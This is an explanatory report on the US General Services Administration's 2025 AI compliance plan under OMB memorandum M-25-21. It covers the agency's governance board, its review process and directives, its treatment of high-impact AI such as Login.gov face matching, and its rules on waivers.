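# The General Services Administration's 2025 AI compliance plan under OMB memorandum M-25-21

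## What the compliance plan is and what it answers to

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs much of the US federal government's purchasing, property and shared technology. In September 2025 it published an AI compliance plan, which gives the agency's answers to a list of questions about how it will follow the White House's rules on federal use of artificial intelligence. Those rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies.

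### Memorandum M-25-21

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It builds on Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump had signed on 23 January. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to speed up their use of AI under the three priorities in the title. For innovation, agencies have to remove internal requirements that slow adoption, share code and data with one another, and favour American products. For governance, each agency names a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) and lets trained lower-level officials accept risk. The public trust requirements are mostly about high-impact AI, which is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect rights or safety. Agencies have to apply minimum practices to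 it, including testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under President Biden in March 2024 with the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under M-24-10, agencies applied minimum practices to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. M-25-21 puts both under the single term "high-impact", but the older terms still appear in GSA's 2025 plan.

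The memorandum covers only what agencies do with AI, and it excludes AI in national security systems. Vought added in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The minimum practices include human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people affected by an AI-enabled decision, but GSA answers to OMB for providing them. Someone who thought GSA had failed to do so would have to sue under another law, such as a privacy or civil rights statute.

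Vought set the deadlines as a number of days from 3 April 2025. GSA is one of the roughly two dozen large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, so, unlike smaller agencies, it must also set up a governance board and write an AI strategy.

| What GSA must do | Section | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | 3(a)(i) | 60 days | 2 June 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | 3(a)(ii) | 90 days | 2 July 2025 |
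| Publish an AI strategy | 2(a) | 180 days | 30 September 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan | 3(b)(ii) | 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | 30 September 2025 |
| Update internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | 3(b)(iii) | 270 days | 29 December 2025 |
| Write a generative AI policy | 3(b)(iv) | 270 days | 29 December 2025 |
| Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI | 4(a)(i) | 365 days | 3 April 2026 |

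Some of these are less strict than they look. Agencies have to update their internal policies only "where necessary", and in the body of the memorandum Vought wrote that they "should" have a generative AI policy, though his closing list of actions gives it the same weight as the others. The April 2026 deadline is stricter, because an agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices by then. That deadline fell six months after the compliance plan was due, so GSA could still be putting those practices in place when it wrote the plan. GSA's next plan is due in September 2027 unless OMB updates the memorandum before then.

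### Plan, strategy, inventory and directive

GSA has four kinds of document about its own use of AI, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Under M-25-21 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, a compliance plan is the document in which an agency sets out how it will "achieve consistency" with the memorandum. Every agency must send one to OMB and post it online, unless it declares in writing that it has no AI covered by the memorandum and expects to have none. On 16 September 2025, two weeks before the deadline, OMB (2025) issued guidance listing the questions that plans had to answer at a minimum. Agencies use the inventory, not the plan, to report whether individual high-impact uses comply with the minimum practices, so GSA's plan describes offices and procedures but doesn't show whether a particular system passed its tests.

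GSA's AI strategy, dated 30 September 2025, sets out the agency's goals for AI. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, Whitman (2025) sorts the agency's AI into three tiers: a general chatbot for all staff, models that GSA's own applications call, and AI features inside existing products, such as face matching in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. He then covers infrastructure, data, workforce, research, risk management and spending, nearly the same topics that Vought set for these strategies.

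The AI use case inventory is a yearly public list of an agency's AI use cases, each of which is an application of AI to one task. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies also report consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI and details of waivers, which are written decisions by a CAIO to excuse a use case from one or more of the minimum practices.

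These three documents are written for OMB and the public and do not bind GSA staff. Employees and contractors must follow the agency's internal directive. When the plan came out, the directive in force was 2185.1A, from June 2024. In its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025), GSA promised to release a new one, 2185.2, "Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA", by 29 December 2025, the memorandum's deadline for internal policies.

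GSA (2025) instead issued directive 2185.1B on 4 November, eight weeks before that date, under the old title and with M-25-21 as its stated basis. GSA (2026) replaced it on 11 March 2026 with 2185.1C, which takes the title planned for 2185.2 and adds a later OMB memorandum, M-26-04. GSA also added a paragraph on AI to its internal data-sharing order to match M-25-21. Neither directive is numbered 2185.2, but in substance GSA had a new policy in place before the deadline.

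### Sixteen questions in three parts

The plan lists 16 questions under 11 headings, with GSA's answer after each question. GSA presents the plan as a response to both M-25-21 and M-25-22, OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI.

Part one, "Strengthening AI governance", covers internal policy, the inventory of AI use cases, and the bodies that oversee AI, which are an executive board called the EDGE Board and a working group called the AI Safety Team. To compile the inventory, the chief AI officer asks every office each year to list its current and planned AI systems, whatever their size. GSA also uses its security authorisations and software requests to find AI across the agency. It reports that none of its use cases qualify for exclusion from individual listing.

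Part two, "Advancing responsible AI innovation", covers GSA's barriers to using AI, its guidance on generative AI, hiring, training and code sharing. Much of it describes what GSA does for other agencies, such as its government-wide training series and USAi, a platform on which agencies can try commercial AI models. This material is relevant to GSA's role in government, but it doesn't help much in judging whether GSA itself follows the memorandum.

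Part three, "Managing risks from the use of AI", covers high-impact AI: the requirements for such systems, how GSA grants waivers, how it shuts down a noncompliant system, and who keeps the records. GSA had issued no waivers when it published the plan.

### What GSA carried over from 2024

A year earlier, GSA had responded to M-24-10 with its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), last updated on 24 September 2024. The two plans have the same 11 headings in the same order. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Details Help to Agencies in Publishing AI Compliance Plans*, the names of the three parts come from the template OMB gave agencies for their 2024 plans.

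By September 2025 OMB had a new template, arranged like M-25-21, with innovation first and public trust last. *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) uses this template. The Department of Health and Human Services also used it, and describes its plan as mirroring the memorandum's main pillars (HHS, 2025). GSA kept the 2024 headings and edited the questions under them. One likely reason is that OMB's guidance came only two weeks before the deadline, when GSA may already have had a draft, though the other departments had no more time.

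Some of the older material is easy to spot:

- GSA named three potential barriers in 2024: procurement of AI solutions, access to high-quality data with scalable infrastructure, and AI models and libraries. The 2025 sentence is the same, and so is nearly all of the answer that follows it.
- A heading in part three still asks which AI is "Safety-Impacting or Rights Impacting". GSA changed the question below it to "high-impact", but a later question, on keeping non-compliant AI from the public, still has the old terms.
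- Among the events that GSA "is actively organizing and participating in" is a hackathon held on 31 July 2024.
- GSA cites the minimum practices "as defined in OMB M-25-210". No such memorandum comes up anywhere else in the plan, and the number looks like M-25-21 typed over M-24-10 with the final zero left behind.
- The 2024 plan had a separate question on how GSA issues and tracks waivers. In 2025 the question is gone and its answer remains, attached to the question before it.

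The 2025 plan also adds new material. The EDGE Board takes over from a separate AI Governance Board, the plan now mentions USAi, and Executive Order 14179 replaces President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as a source of the board's duties. GSA also rewrote its answer to the question of how it decides which AI uses are high-impact, and the new answer explains less. In 2024, GSA said that the AI Safety Team reviewed a use case and made a recommendation, and the board signed off. The 2025 answer mainly lists requirements for AI that GSA already counts as high-impact, with one sentence saying that the AI Safety Team assesses use cases under the board's guidance.

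GSA's answer about incentives and responsible offices for sharing code also got weaker. In 2024, GSA wrote that public sharing counted in relevant teams' performance evaluations, and it named the two offices in charge. In 2025, it answered the same question with a list of programmes and events.

Stable policy could explain a fair amount of the repeated wording in GSA's two plans. The duty to publish a plan comes from a 2020 statute, and the two-year cycle running to 2036 was already in place for the 2024 round, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. The grounds for a waiver are also the same in both plans, which allow one if meeting a requirement would raise overall risks to safety or rights or would seriously obstruct critical operations. If GSA still collects its inventory the same way, it has no reason to reword its description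 of the process.

Stability doesn't explain the hackathon or the mistyped number, though. Those look like the result of someone refilling a form without reading it through. The answer about barriers is more serious, since removing barriers is the first thing Vought asked of agencies. In the strategy from the same month, Whitman credits GSA with new government-wide price agreements for AI products and a faster security review called FedRAMP 20x. Both bear directly on the procurement barrier, but the plan's answer mentions neither. GSA may have thought they belonged in the strategy. Even so, continuity seems to explain most of the governance and waiver text, and refilling the form seems to explain the leftovers. A sentence that appears in both years' plans is weak evidence that GSA reconsidered the matter in 2025.

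### Later versions and new names

GSA has continued to revise the text. The strategy originally had its own web page, GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), which survives in a copy saved on 8 October 2025. GSA later combined the strategy and plan on one page, last updated on 11 May 2026. On that page, the AI Safety Team appears as the AI Oversight Committee. The plan's description of its work is otherwise the same, so only the name seems to have changed. GSA made the change after 4 November 2025, when it still used "AI Safety Team" in directive 2185.1B. The combined page was last updated two months after GSA issued directive 2185.1C, but it still contains the promise to release directive 2185.2 by December 2025 and the "M-25-210" typo.

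The month under the plan's title helps identify the version, because copies with the same page number on GSA's servers contain different texts. One has the September 2025 plan in its original wording. Another, GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), has the answers to M-24-10 with a few quiet edits. The edits removed the Chief Diversity and Inclusion Officer from the list of board members and cut a paragraph on GSA's guide to buying generative AI, written in support of Executive Order 14110, but kept the board's duties under that order.

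The names changed again at the end of September 2026, when President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, and it gives the new term the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence act, so the new label doesn't change which systems the memorandum covers.

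GSA had changed its governance page by 16 October. GSA's *SI governance* (2026) lists a "Chief SI Officer", an "SI Governance Board" and an "SI Oversight Committee", with much the same roles as their predecessors, which had "AI" in their names. The renaming was still incomplete, because one menu on the page offers "SI strategies and compliance plan" and another calls the same document "AI strategies and compliance plan".

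## Who decides on AI inside GSA

GSA divides decisions about AI among its Chief AI Officer (CAIO), an executive board and a working group. The working group can approve tests and research by itself. AI meant for real use also needs the CAIO's approval, and the board has the final say on high-impact AI.

### The EDGE Board

M-25-21 requires an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or someone of equivalent rank, with the chief AI officer (CAIO) as vice-chair. The board must include representatives from IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must also include representatives from other fields, such as procurement, human capital, customer experience and programme evaluation, "when relevant". Agencies may use an existing board.

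GSA gave it to the Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive Board, or EDGE Board, which also sets and funds the agency's data priorities under a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking. GSA's Deputy Administrator chairs it, the CAIO co-chairs it, and it reports to the Administrator, who heads the agency. In the plan, GSA lists 20 other members, who fall into rough groups:

| Function | Members |
|---|---|
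| Technology, security and privacy | Chief Information Officer, Chief Information Security Officer, Chief Privacy Officer, Chief Technology Officer |
| Law, rights and staff | General Counsel, head of the Office of Civil Rights, Chief Human Capital Officer |
| Money and administration | Chief Financial Officer, Chief Administrative Services Officer, heads of Mission Assurance and Strategic Communication |
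| Evidence and performance | Evaluation Officer, Statistical Official, Performance Improvement Officer |
| Purchasing and policy | Chief Acquisition Officer, heads of Government-wide Policy and Small and Disadvantaged Business Utilization |
| Operating divisions | Leaders of the Federal Acquisition Service, Public Buildings Service and Technology Transformation Services |

The board's membership covers nearly everything Vought asked for. No member is specifically assigned to represent civil liberties, though the civil rights office or the privacy officer could reasonably do so. The lack of a customer experience representative is a clearer gap. GSA's 2024 board included a Chief Customer Officer, but this one does not, even though Whitman describes pilots of public-facing chatbots in the strategy.

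The board's main job is to decide how much AI risk GSA will tolerate. It defines how to rank the likelihood and impact of harm, sets the thresholds, and chooses the factors in the rubric for scoring use cases. It also sets the agency's AI goals and priorities, and checks the inventory and compliance plan that GSA sends to OMB. Its power over AI spending is less clear. In the plan, GSA makes the board responsible for funding data priorities, and Whitman adds that it reviews proposed AI investments, but neither mentions a separate AI budget.

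### The route of a use case

The AI Safety Team sits below the board and has members from ten offices, including IT, civil rights, legal, finance and the two big operating services. The team assesses risks, but it also promotes AI by looking for opportunities to use it, training staff and encouraging investment in American AI products. In 2024, the CAIO assigned each use case a "steward" from the team, who had to summarise the proposal in their own words and present it to the other members. GSA doesn't mention stewards in the 2025 plan or in directive 2185.1B, which sets out the current process.

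Suppose the team behind Login.gov wants to add a new face-matching tool. Under 2185.1B, GSA would handle it like this:

1. The system owner registers the tool with the AI Safety Team. The owner has to do so again after any significant change, and when retiring the tool.
2. An executive sponsor backs the proposal, checks that it fits the board's risk posture, and brings in the legal, privacy and IT offices.
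3. The AI Safety Team scores the tool against the rubric. It also enforces GSA's privacy assessments and security authorisations, and records its decision and reasons.
4. The CAIO reviews and approves the tool, because it is for production.
5. The EDGE Board makes the final decision, because face matching on Login.gov is high-impact.

Lower-stakes requests go through fewer steps. A tool that drafts market research for contracting officers would probably need only the first four. The AI Safety Team can decide alone on capability assessments, research projects and applications that GSA has already approved. The CAIO can also define categories of AI that don't have to go through either body. GSA doesn't list any such categories among the directive's roles, so the size of this exception is unclear.

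M-25-21 directs agencies to let trained officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and GSA does this for tests and research. Decisions on high-impact AI go to the top of the agency, which seems sensible given how few such systems GSA is likely to have. But M-25-21 requires one individual to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use, and GSA's directive doesn't include that person in its list of roles.

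### Finding AI that nobody registered

All of this depends on system owners registering their tools. GSA checks that they do through its yearly request to every office for the AI use case inventory, and through the CAIO's periodic reviews and audits. The CAIO also works with the Chief Information Officer's staff to spot AI that an office forgot to list. They look through paperwork that offices have to file anyway. A new system needs an authorisation to operate, which is a formal decision that it is secure enough to run. Technology purchases are reviewed under a federal IT acquisition law, and staff have to request new software. Employees should also report any AI they think is unregistered.

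These checks work better when GSA brings in something new than when a vendor switches on an AI feature in software the agency already uses. According to Whitman, adding AI to an existing tool triggers a new security authorisation, but someone at GSA has to notice the change first. GSA doesn't report how many unlisted systems it has found through these checks, so its description of the inventory as "comprehensive and complete" is hard to test.

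Production systems must also be re-registered every year, which may be too infrequent. Bordoloi (2026), in *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*, reports that Bill English argued that annual security reviews no longer suffice for AI that can change significantly within weeks. English is the chief AI officer of GSA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, not GSA's own CAIO.

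### The promised directive and M-26-04

GSA revised its existing directive twice, as 2185.1B and 2185.1C, instead of issuing the promised directive 2185.2. The second revision is dated 11 March 2026, probably because that was the deadline in OMB memorandum M-26-04 for agencies to update their procurement policies.

M-26-04 carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to agencies' purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets two principles for these models. Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means a developer shouldn't intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks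 for those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies have to write both principles into new LLM contracts. They must also request some basic documents from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the contract terms should let the agency terminate for default. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending the contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

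Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right about the minimum requirements, since the vendor or developer writes most of the documents they require. Agencies can ask for more, including bias test results, but those also come from the vendor.

M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to change who decides on AI. But GSA posted 2185.1C, the March revision of 2185.1B, without the list of roles that came with its predecessor, which leaves it unclear whether those roles survived. The summary of changes mentions only alignment with executive orders and OMB memoranda. Two months later, GSA's *AI governance* page still described a CAIO, a governance board and an oversight committee (the AI Safety Team's new name) that takes in use cases and develops the risk rubric. GSA described the same arrangement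 in October 2026, under the new "SI" names, so the CAIO and the two bodies survived. On the May 2026 strategy page, the board also still approves high-impact uses. The finer rules, such as the executive sponsor's duties, probably survived too, but there is less evidence for that.

GSA also seems to have edited 2185.1C after signing it, since two copies with the same number and signature date differ. The earlier copy, from GSA, has the old title, "Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA", and covers the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for contract disputes. The newer copy has the title planned for 2185.2 and leaves out the tribunal.

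### Who chairs the board

GSA's documents disagree about who runs the EDGE Board, and two of them contradict themselves.

| Document | Chair of the board |
|---|---|
| M-25-21 | An official at deputy secretary level, with the CAIO as vice-chair |
| Compliance plan | The Deputy Administrator, with the CAIO as co-chair |
| AI strategy | The CAIO in one sentence, then the Chief Data Officer and Deputy Administrator as co-chairs |
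| Directive 2185.1B | The CAIO in one paragraph, though a later one calls the CAIO co-chair |

The plan is closest to M-25-21, and it matches GSA's 2024 arrangement, in which the Deputy Administrator chaired the board and the CAIO chaired the AI Safety Team. The directive was probably just loosely drafted, with the two bodies put in the same sentence about the CAIO's duties. But the directive is the document that binds staff, and if the CAIO did chair both bodies, GSA would conflict with M-25-21. The official who approves production AI would also run the board that is supposed to check those approvals.

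Konkel (2026), in *GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader*, reported on 30 September that Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch was leaving. Unless someone fills the post, even in an acting role, the board will have only one of the leaders identified in GSA's documents, the CAIO.

### The CAIO as promoter and evaluator

When GSA published the plan, its CAIO was Zach Whitman, who wrote the AI strategy. The CAIO is also GSA's Chief Data Officer. Reynolds, in *Dr. Zach Whitman*, credits Whitman with a key role in developing GSAi, the internal chatbot that became USAi. Whitman has also promoted GSA's AI work in public, such as in GovCIO's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*.

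The plan makes the same official responsible for checking AI. Before GSA uses a high-impact system, the CAIO or someone the CAIO chooses must conduct "an independent evaluation" of it. M-25-21 requires a reviewer inside the agency who "has not been involved in the development" of the AI. Whitman could meet that requirement for a system that another office built, but hardly for a high-impact tool built on USAi, so he would have to choose someone else to evaluate it.

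There are good reasons to combine these roles. OMB wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, and an official who already knows the data and the systems can review a proposal faster than a newcomer. Combining the roles also makes it clear who is accountable if something goes wrong. OMB asks CAIOs both to promote AI and to oversee compliance, and it lets agencies appoint an existing official such as the Chief Data Officer. At GSA, the board rather than the CAIO makes the final decision on high-impact AI, and its members include the general counsel, the privacy officer and the head of civil rights.

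The CAIO is involved at every stage of the board's decision. The AI Safety Team reports to the CAIO, who also approves production uses, evaluates high-impact ones and co-chairs the board. The other members may therefore rely on a file that the CAIO and the CAIO's staff put together. Choosing someone else as evaluator only partly solves this problem if that person works for the CAIO, since few people want to tell their boss that a favourite project isn't ready.

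The case against having the CAIO both promote and oversee AI seems stronger for the evaluation than for the rest of the job. OMB designed the job to include both roles, and splitting it would slow GSA down. The evaluation is a much smaller task, and GSA could give it to someone outside the CAIO's chain of command. The Evaluation Officer, who already sits on the board, might be a good choice, with technical help. GSA can comply with M-25-21 without that much separation, as long as it picks an uninvolved reviewer each time.

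### GSA among other agencies

In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) compared agencies' AI governance for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. She argues that M-25-21 gives agencies more discretion than the Biden-era rules did, and that they will use it unevenly because their staff and resources differ so much. One of her examples is independent review, which M-24-10 assigned to the CAIO or an agency advisory board. M-25-21 allows any internal reviewer who didn't help develop the system. GSA's 2025 wording is close to M-24-10's rule and may be left over from it.

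Langevin also warns that some CAIOs are only acting in the role, or combine it with unrelated work and have little support. She attributes some of the unevenness to a lack of uniform qualifications. That goes a little too far, because M-25-21 requires "significant expertise in AI" and, at large agencies, a senior post, but it doesn't define that expertise or set a minimum budget or staff. GSA's CAIO also has a second job in data governance, but that work is related to AI.

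Her broader worry about weak institutions applies less to GSA than to an agency like the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which was still working out procedures for its AI governance body. GSA has a working group, a board and a written process connecting them. She singles out the AI Safety Team as GSA's way of reviewing potential high-impact uses. She also mistakenly lists GSA's existing waivers as "undisclosed", though GSA stated in the plan that it had issued none.

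About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, and the cuts hit GSA's in-house software team, 18F. Many of the AI specialists hired under President Biden were still on probation, which made them easier to lay off. In the plan, GSA still describes the "AI Talent Surge" it launched in fiscal year 2024, but it doesn't say how many of those recruits remain or how many people work on the AI Safety Team. Under 2185.1B, that team needs expertise in software development, data science, privacy and security, and has to handle every use case that GSA's offices register.

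## How GSA treats high-impact AI

In its compliance plan, GSA accepts M-25-21's category of high-impact AI and adds a stricter one, "higher-impact" AI, but doesn't say what belongs in it.

### The definition and the minimum practices

AI is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

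- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The phrase "principal basis" in the definition is hard to apply. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a tool can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. But AI that plays only a small part in a serious decision isn't high-impact. A tool that scores benefit applicants for likely fraud would probably be high-impact, while one that files their applications by topic probably would not.

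Vought also listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Many, such as medical diagnosis and immigration risk assessments, have little to do with GSA. Others are closer to its work: fire safety systems in buildings, access to government facilities, federal hiring and firing, and biometric checks for access to benefits systems. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining to the CAIO in writing why a use doesn't meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary of that decision.

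GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025), which predates M-25-21, had a column for the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. It listed "Neither" for a tool that checks whether technology solicitations contain required language. M-25-21's single high-impact category is simpler, but agencies now have one list of practices for very different risks. For example, checking for racial bias makes much more sense for a benefits decision than for a fire alarm.

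M-25-21 has seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data has to find another way, such as querying the system and studying its answers.
2. Write an impact assessment. It covers the AI's purpose, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule for reassessment. It also includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk.
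3. Monitor the AI for harm and for changes in its performance or context.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

### GSA's two tiers

GSA's plan sets requirements of its own, some for all high-impact AI and some only for the "higher-impact" tier, and system owners must carry them out.

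| GSA's requirement | When | Compared with M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| **All high-impact AI** | | |
| AI impact statement | Before use | Matches the impact assessment |
| Plan for real-world testing and "contestability" | Before use | Matches on testing; M-25-21 treats appeals as a separate practice |
| Independent evaluation of the system | Before use | Broader, since M-25-21 requires independent review only of the impact assessment |
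| Monitoring, with thresholds for human review | During use | Slightly more specific |
| Training, and human checks on the AI's decisions | During use | Roughly the same |
| Plain-language public notice | During use | Goes beyond M-25-21, which requires an inventory entry but no notice in the product |
| **"Higher-impact" AI** | | |
| Checks for bias and for disparate impact on protected groups | Before use | Goes beyond the required assessment of civil rights effects |
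| User testing, public comments and customer surveys | Before use | M-25-21 requires a feedback option, where appropriate, but recommends these methods without requiring them |
| Studies of discrimination by the AI | During use | More specific than M-25-21's general monitoring |
| Notice to people negatively affected | During use | Goes beyond M-25-21 |
| Fallback and escalation options | During use | Overlaps with M-25-21's human review and appeals |
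| Opt-out where practicable | During use | Goes beyond M-25-21, which mentions opting out only for pilots |

GSA's additions are mostly good. An agency that checks only for deliberate discrimination, for example, could easily miss disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Telling people that AI contributed to a bad outcome also makes an appeal more realistic, since few people challenge a decision they don't know about.

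An owner who followed only GSA's basic tier could fall short of M-25-21. The memorandum's practices on appeals and public feedback apply to all high-impact AI, where appropriate, but GSA puts its main versions of them in the upper tier. On these points, the basic tier requires only that the test plan demonstrate "contestability". GSA also leaves the fail-safe and the signed risk acceptance out of both tiers, although its impact statement may cover the signature.

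The plan doesn't define "higher-impact", so an owner can't tell from it which list applies. The tier may be left over from the old rights-impacting category, since most of its items concern discrimination and people's ability to challenge or avoid AI. The AI strategy doesn't resolve this. In it, Whitman requires "covered AI systems" to mitigate discrimination and provide human alternatives or fallback options, but doesn't mention two tiers.

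OMB asked how GSA reviews each current and planned use of AI to decide whether it is high-impact, and whether GSA has extra criteria for this. GSA answered mainly with the list of requirements above. In its 2024 answer, GSA said it looked at the data, the intended outcome and the potential for bias or harm, and asked whether the AI was involved in decisions about health, safety, privacy or civil liberties. It also said explicitly that it had no extra criteria.

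GSA probably has a method for classifying AI use cases, since its AI Safety Team scores them against a rubric. But neither the plan nor GSA's November 2025 directive gives the rubric's questions or scores, so outsiders can't use it to predict how GSA would classify a new tool.

### Face matching on Login.gov

Login.gov is the clearest example of high-impact AI at GSA. GSA launched it in 2017, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) reports over 100 million accounts and use by 54 agencies and states.

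Some agencies had avoided Login.gov because it didn't meet IAL2, a widely used standard for proving identity remotely, as Biometric Update's *Login.gov records state-level wins amid wider efforts to achieve IAL2 status* explains. That gave GSA good reason to add face matching. GSA opened the feature to agencies in October 2024, after months of testing and an independent certification that it met a government-backed standard, according to Government Executive's *GSA's Login to offer face recognition to customer agencies* (2024).

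According to the 2025 inventory, which GSA last updated on 28 April 2026, the system is deployed. It checks whether an uploaded identity document looks authentic, compares its photo with the user's selfie, checks that the selfie shows a live person, and looks for signs of fraud. The comparison is one-to-one, meaning the software checks whether the two pictures show the same person and doesn't search a database of faces.

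Whitman calls face matching high-impact in the strategy, in line with M-25-21's presumption about biometric access to benefits systems. If the software wrongly rejects someone, that person may be unable to apply for help they are entitled to.

GSA launched face matching before OMB issued M-25-21, but the memorandum also covers existing AI. The impact statement should weigh the fraud that face matching prevents against the harm to people it wrongly rejects. A realistic test would include old licence photos, cheap phones and bad lighting, and would check that a rejected user can contest the result. Someone who didn't help develop the system must then evaluate it.

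Once the system is in use, GSA needs a threshold, such as a sudden rise in rejections, that triggers human review. It also has to train staff, keep people checking the system's decisions, and tell users in plain language that AI is examining their faces. The inventory entry provides part of that public notice.

Login.gov also seems an obvious candidate for the "higher-impact" tier. GSA would then have to compare rejection rates by race, sex and other protected characteristics before and after launch. It would also have to notify people who are adversely affected and offer them an alternative. The roadmap includes "alternative pathways for hard-to-verify populations", which could serve as a fallback. It is less clear whether users could opt out, because Government Executive describes face matching as optional for agencies, and users may not have a choice if their agency has adopted it.

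The most important missing information is the accuracy figures. A certificate is useful evidence that the process meets a standard, but it doesn't by itself show whether the software wrongly rejects some groups more often than others. Whitman promises testing and monitoring to prevent discrimination, but neither the strategy nor the inventory's web table gives error rates by group. Only some accounts will go through face matching, but the service is so large that even a small difference in error rates between groups could affect many people.

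### Drafting tools and recommendations

GSA's 2025 inventory has 49 entries, of which 29 are in development or acquisition, three are pilots and 17 are deployed. Most are much less risky than Login.gov. They include chatbots that answer questions about leasing policy, software that routes help-desk tickets, and a tool for spotting bad product photos. One entry, "Tier 1 Use Cases", covers a group of low-stakes experiments with non-sensitive information.

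The web table gives each entry's name, purpose, topic, type of AI and stage of development. It has no column for impact, so the public can learn from the strategy, but not from the table, that Login.gov is high-impact. OMB required agencies to report every high-impact use individually, even if it relied on an ordinary commercial product. Login.gov has its own entry, but this doesn't show that it is high-impact, because dozens of tools that probably aren't high-impact also have their own entries.

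A chatbot that drafts procurement text is easy to classify. If a contracting officer has it draft a market research summary and then corrects the draft, the output isn't a principal basis for awarding the contract, because it doesn't decide which company wins. It might become one if the chatbot invented a fact about a supplier and the officer relied on that fact to exclude the company.

AI that recommends actions is harder to classify. Whitman describes "co-pilots" that gather the relevant regulations, check inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers. Suppose a co-pilot recommends rejecting a vendor. If the officer reads the cited rules and reaches an independent view, the AI is arguably just a research aid. If the officer usually accepts the recommendation after a quick look, its output looks much more like a principal basis for the decision, even though a person signs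 it.

The effect on the vendor must also fit the definition. Losing a contract is a material harm, but M-25-21 doesn't list contract awards among the categories it presumes to be high-impact. GSA could reasonably argue either way about whether a contract counts as access to "critical government resources".

SINSpector, a tool in development, raises a similar question. It is meant to find prohibited or out-of-scope products on GSA Advantage, the agency's online store for government buyers. If staff removed products mainly because SINSpector flagged them, vendors could lose sales. GSA cites staffing reductions as one reason for building it, and short-staffed reviewers are more likely to accept what the software suggests. GSA should therefore check how staff actually use such a tool and repeat the classification if their habits change.

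### Exemptions, waivers and termination

GSA exempts high-impact AI from its requirements in three situations:

- GSA is evaluating a product it doesn't yet use, solely to decide whether to buy it.
- GSA is evaluating AI because the provider is a target of regulatory enforcement.
- The AI is for research and development.

M-25-21 also excludes research, except research meant to develop particular AI applications for agency use. GSA omits that exception, so its wording would exempt a project to build a better face matcher for Login.gov, even though the memorandum would cover it.

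The difference may not matter much while a prototype stays in the lab, since most of the practices concern deployment, but it matters more if GSA tests the prototype on real users and still calls it research. M-25-21 has separate rules for pilots, which must be small, short and certified by the CAIO. The agency must also let people opt in and out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. GSA's plan does not include these conditions.

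The CAIO can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. GSA says it has no additional criteria. It also requires the EDGE Board to approve each waiver, whereas M-25-21 leaves the decision to the CAIO in coordination with other officials. GSA must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and reassess it every year.

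The second ground for a waiver is vague, since an office could describe almost any delay to an important service as an unacceptable impediment. GSA would benefit from criteria for applying it. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review, which is also vague but at least makes clear that waivers should be rare. GSA's lack of criteria had done no visible harm by September 2025, when the agency reported that it had never issued a waiver.

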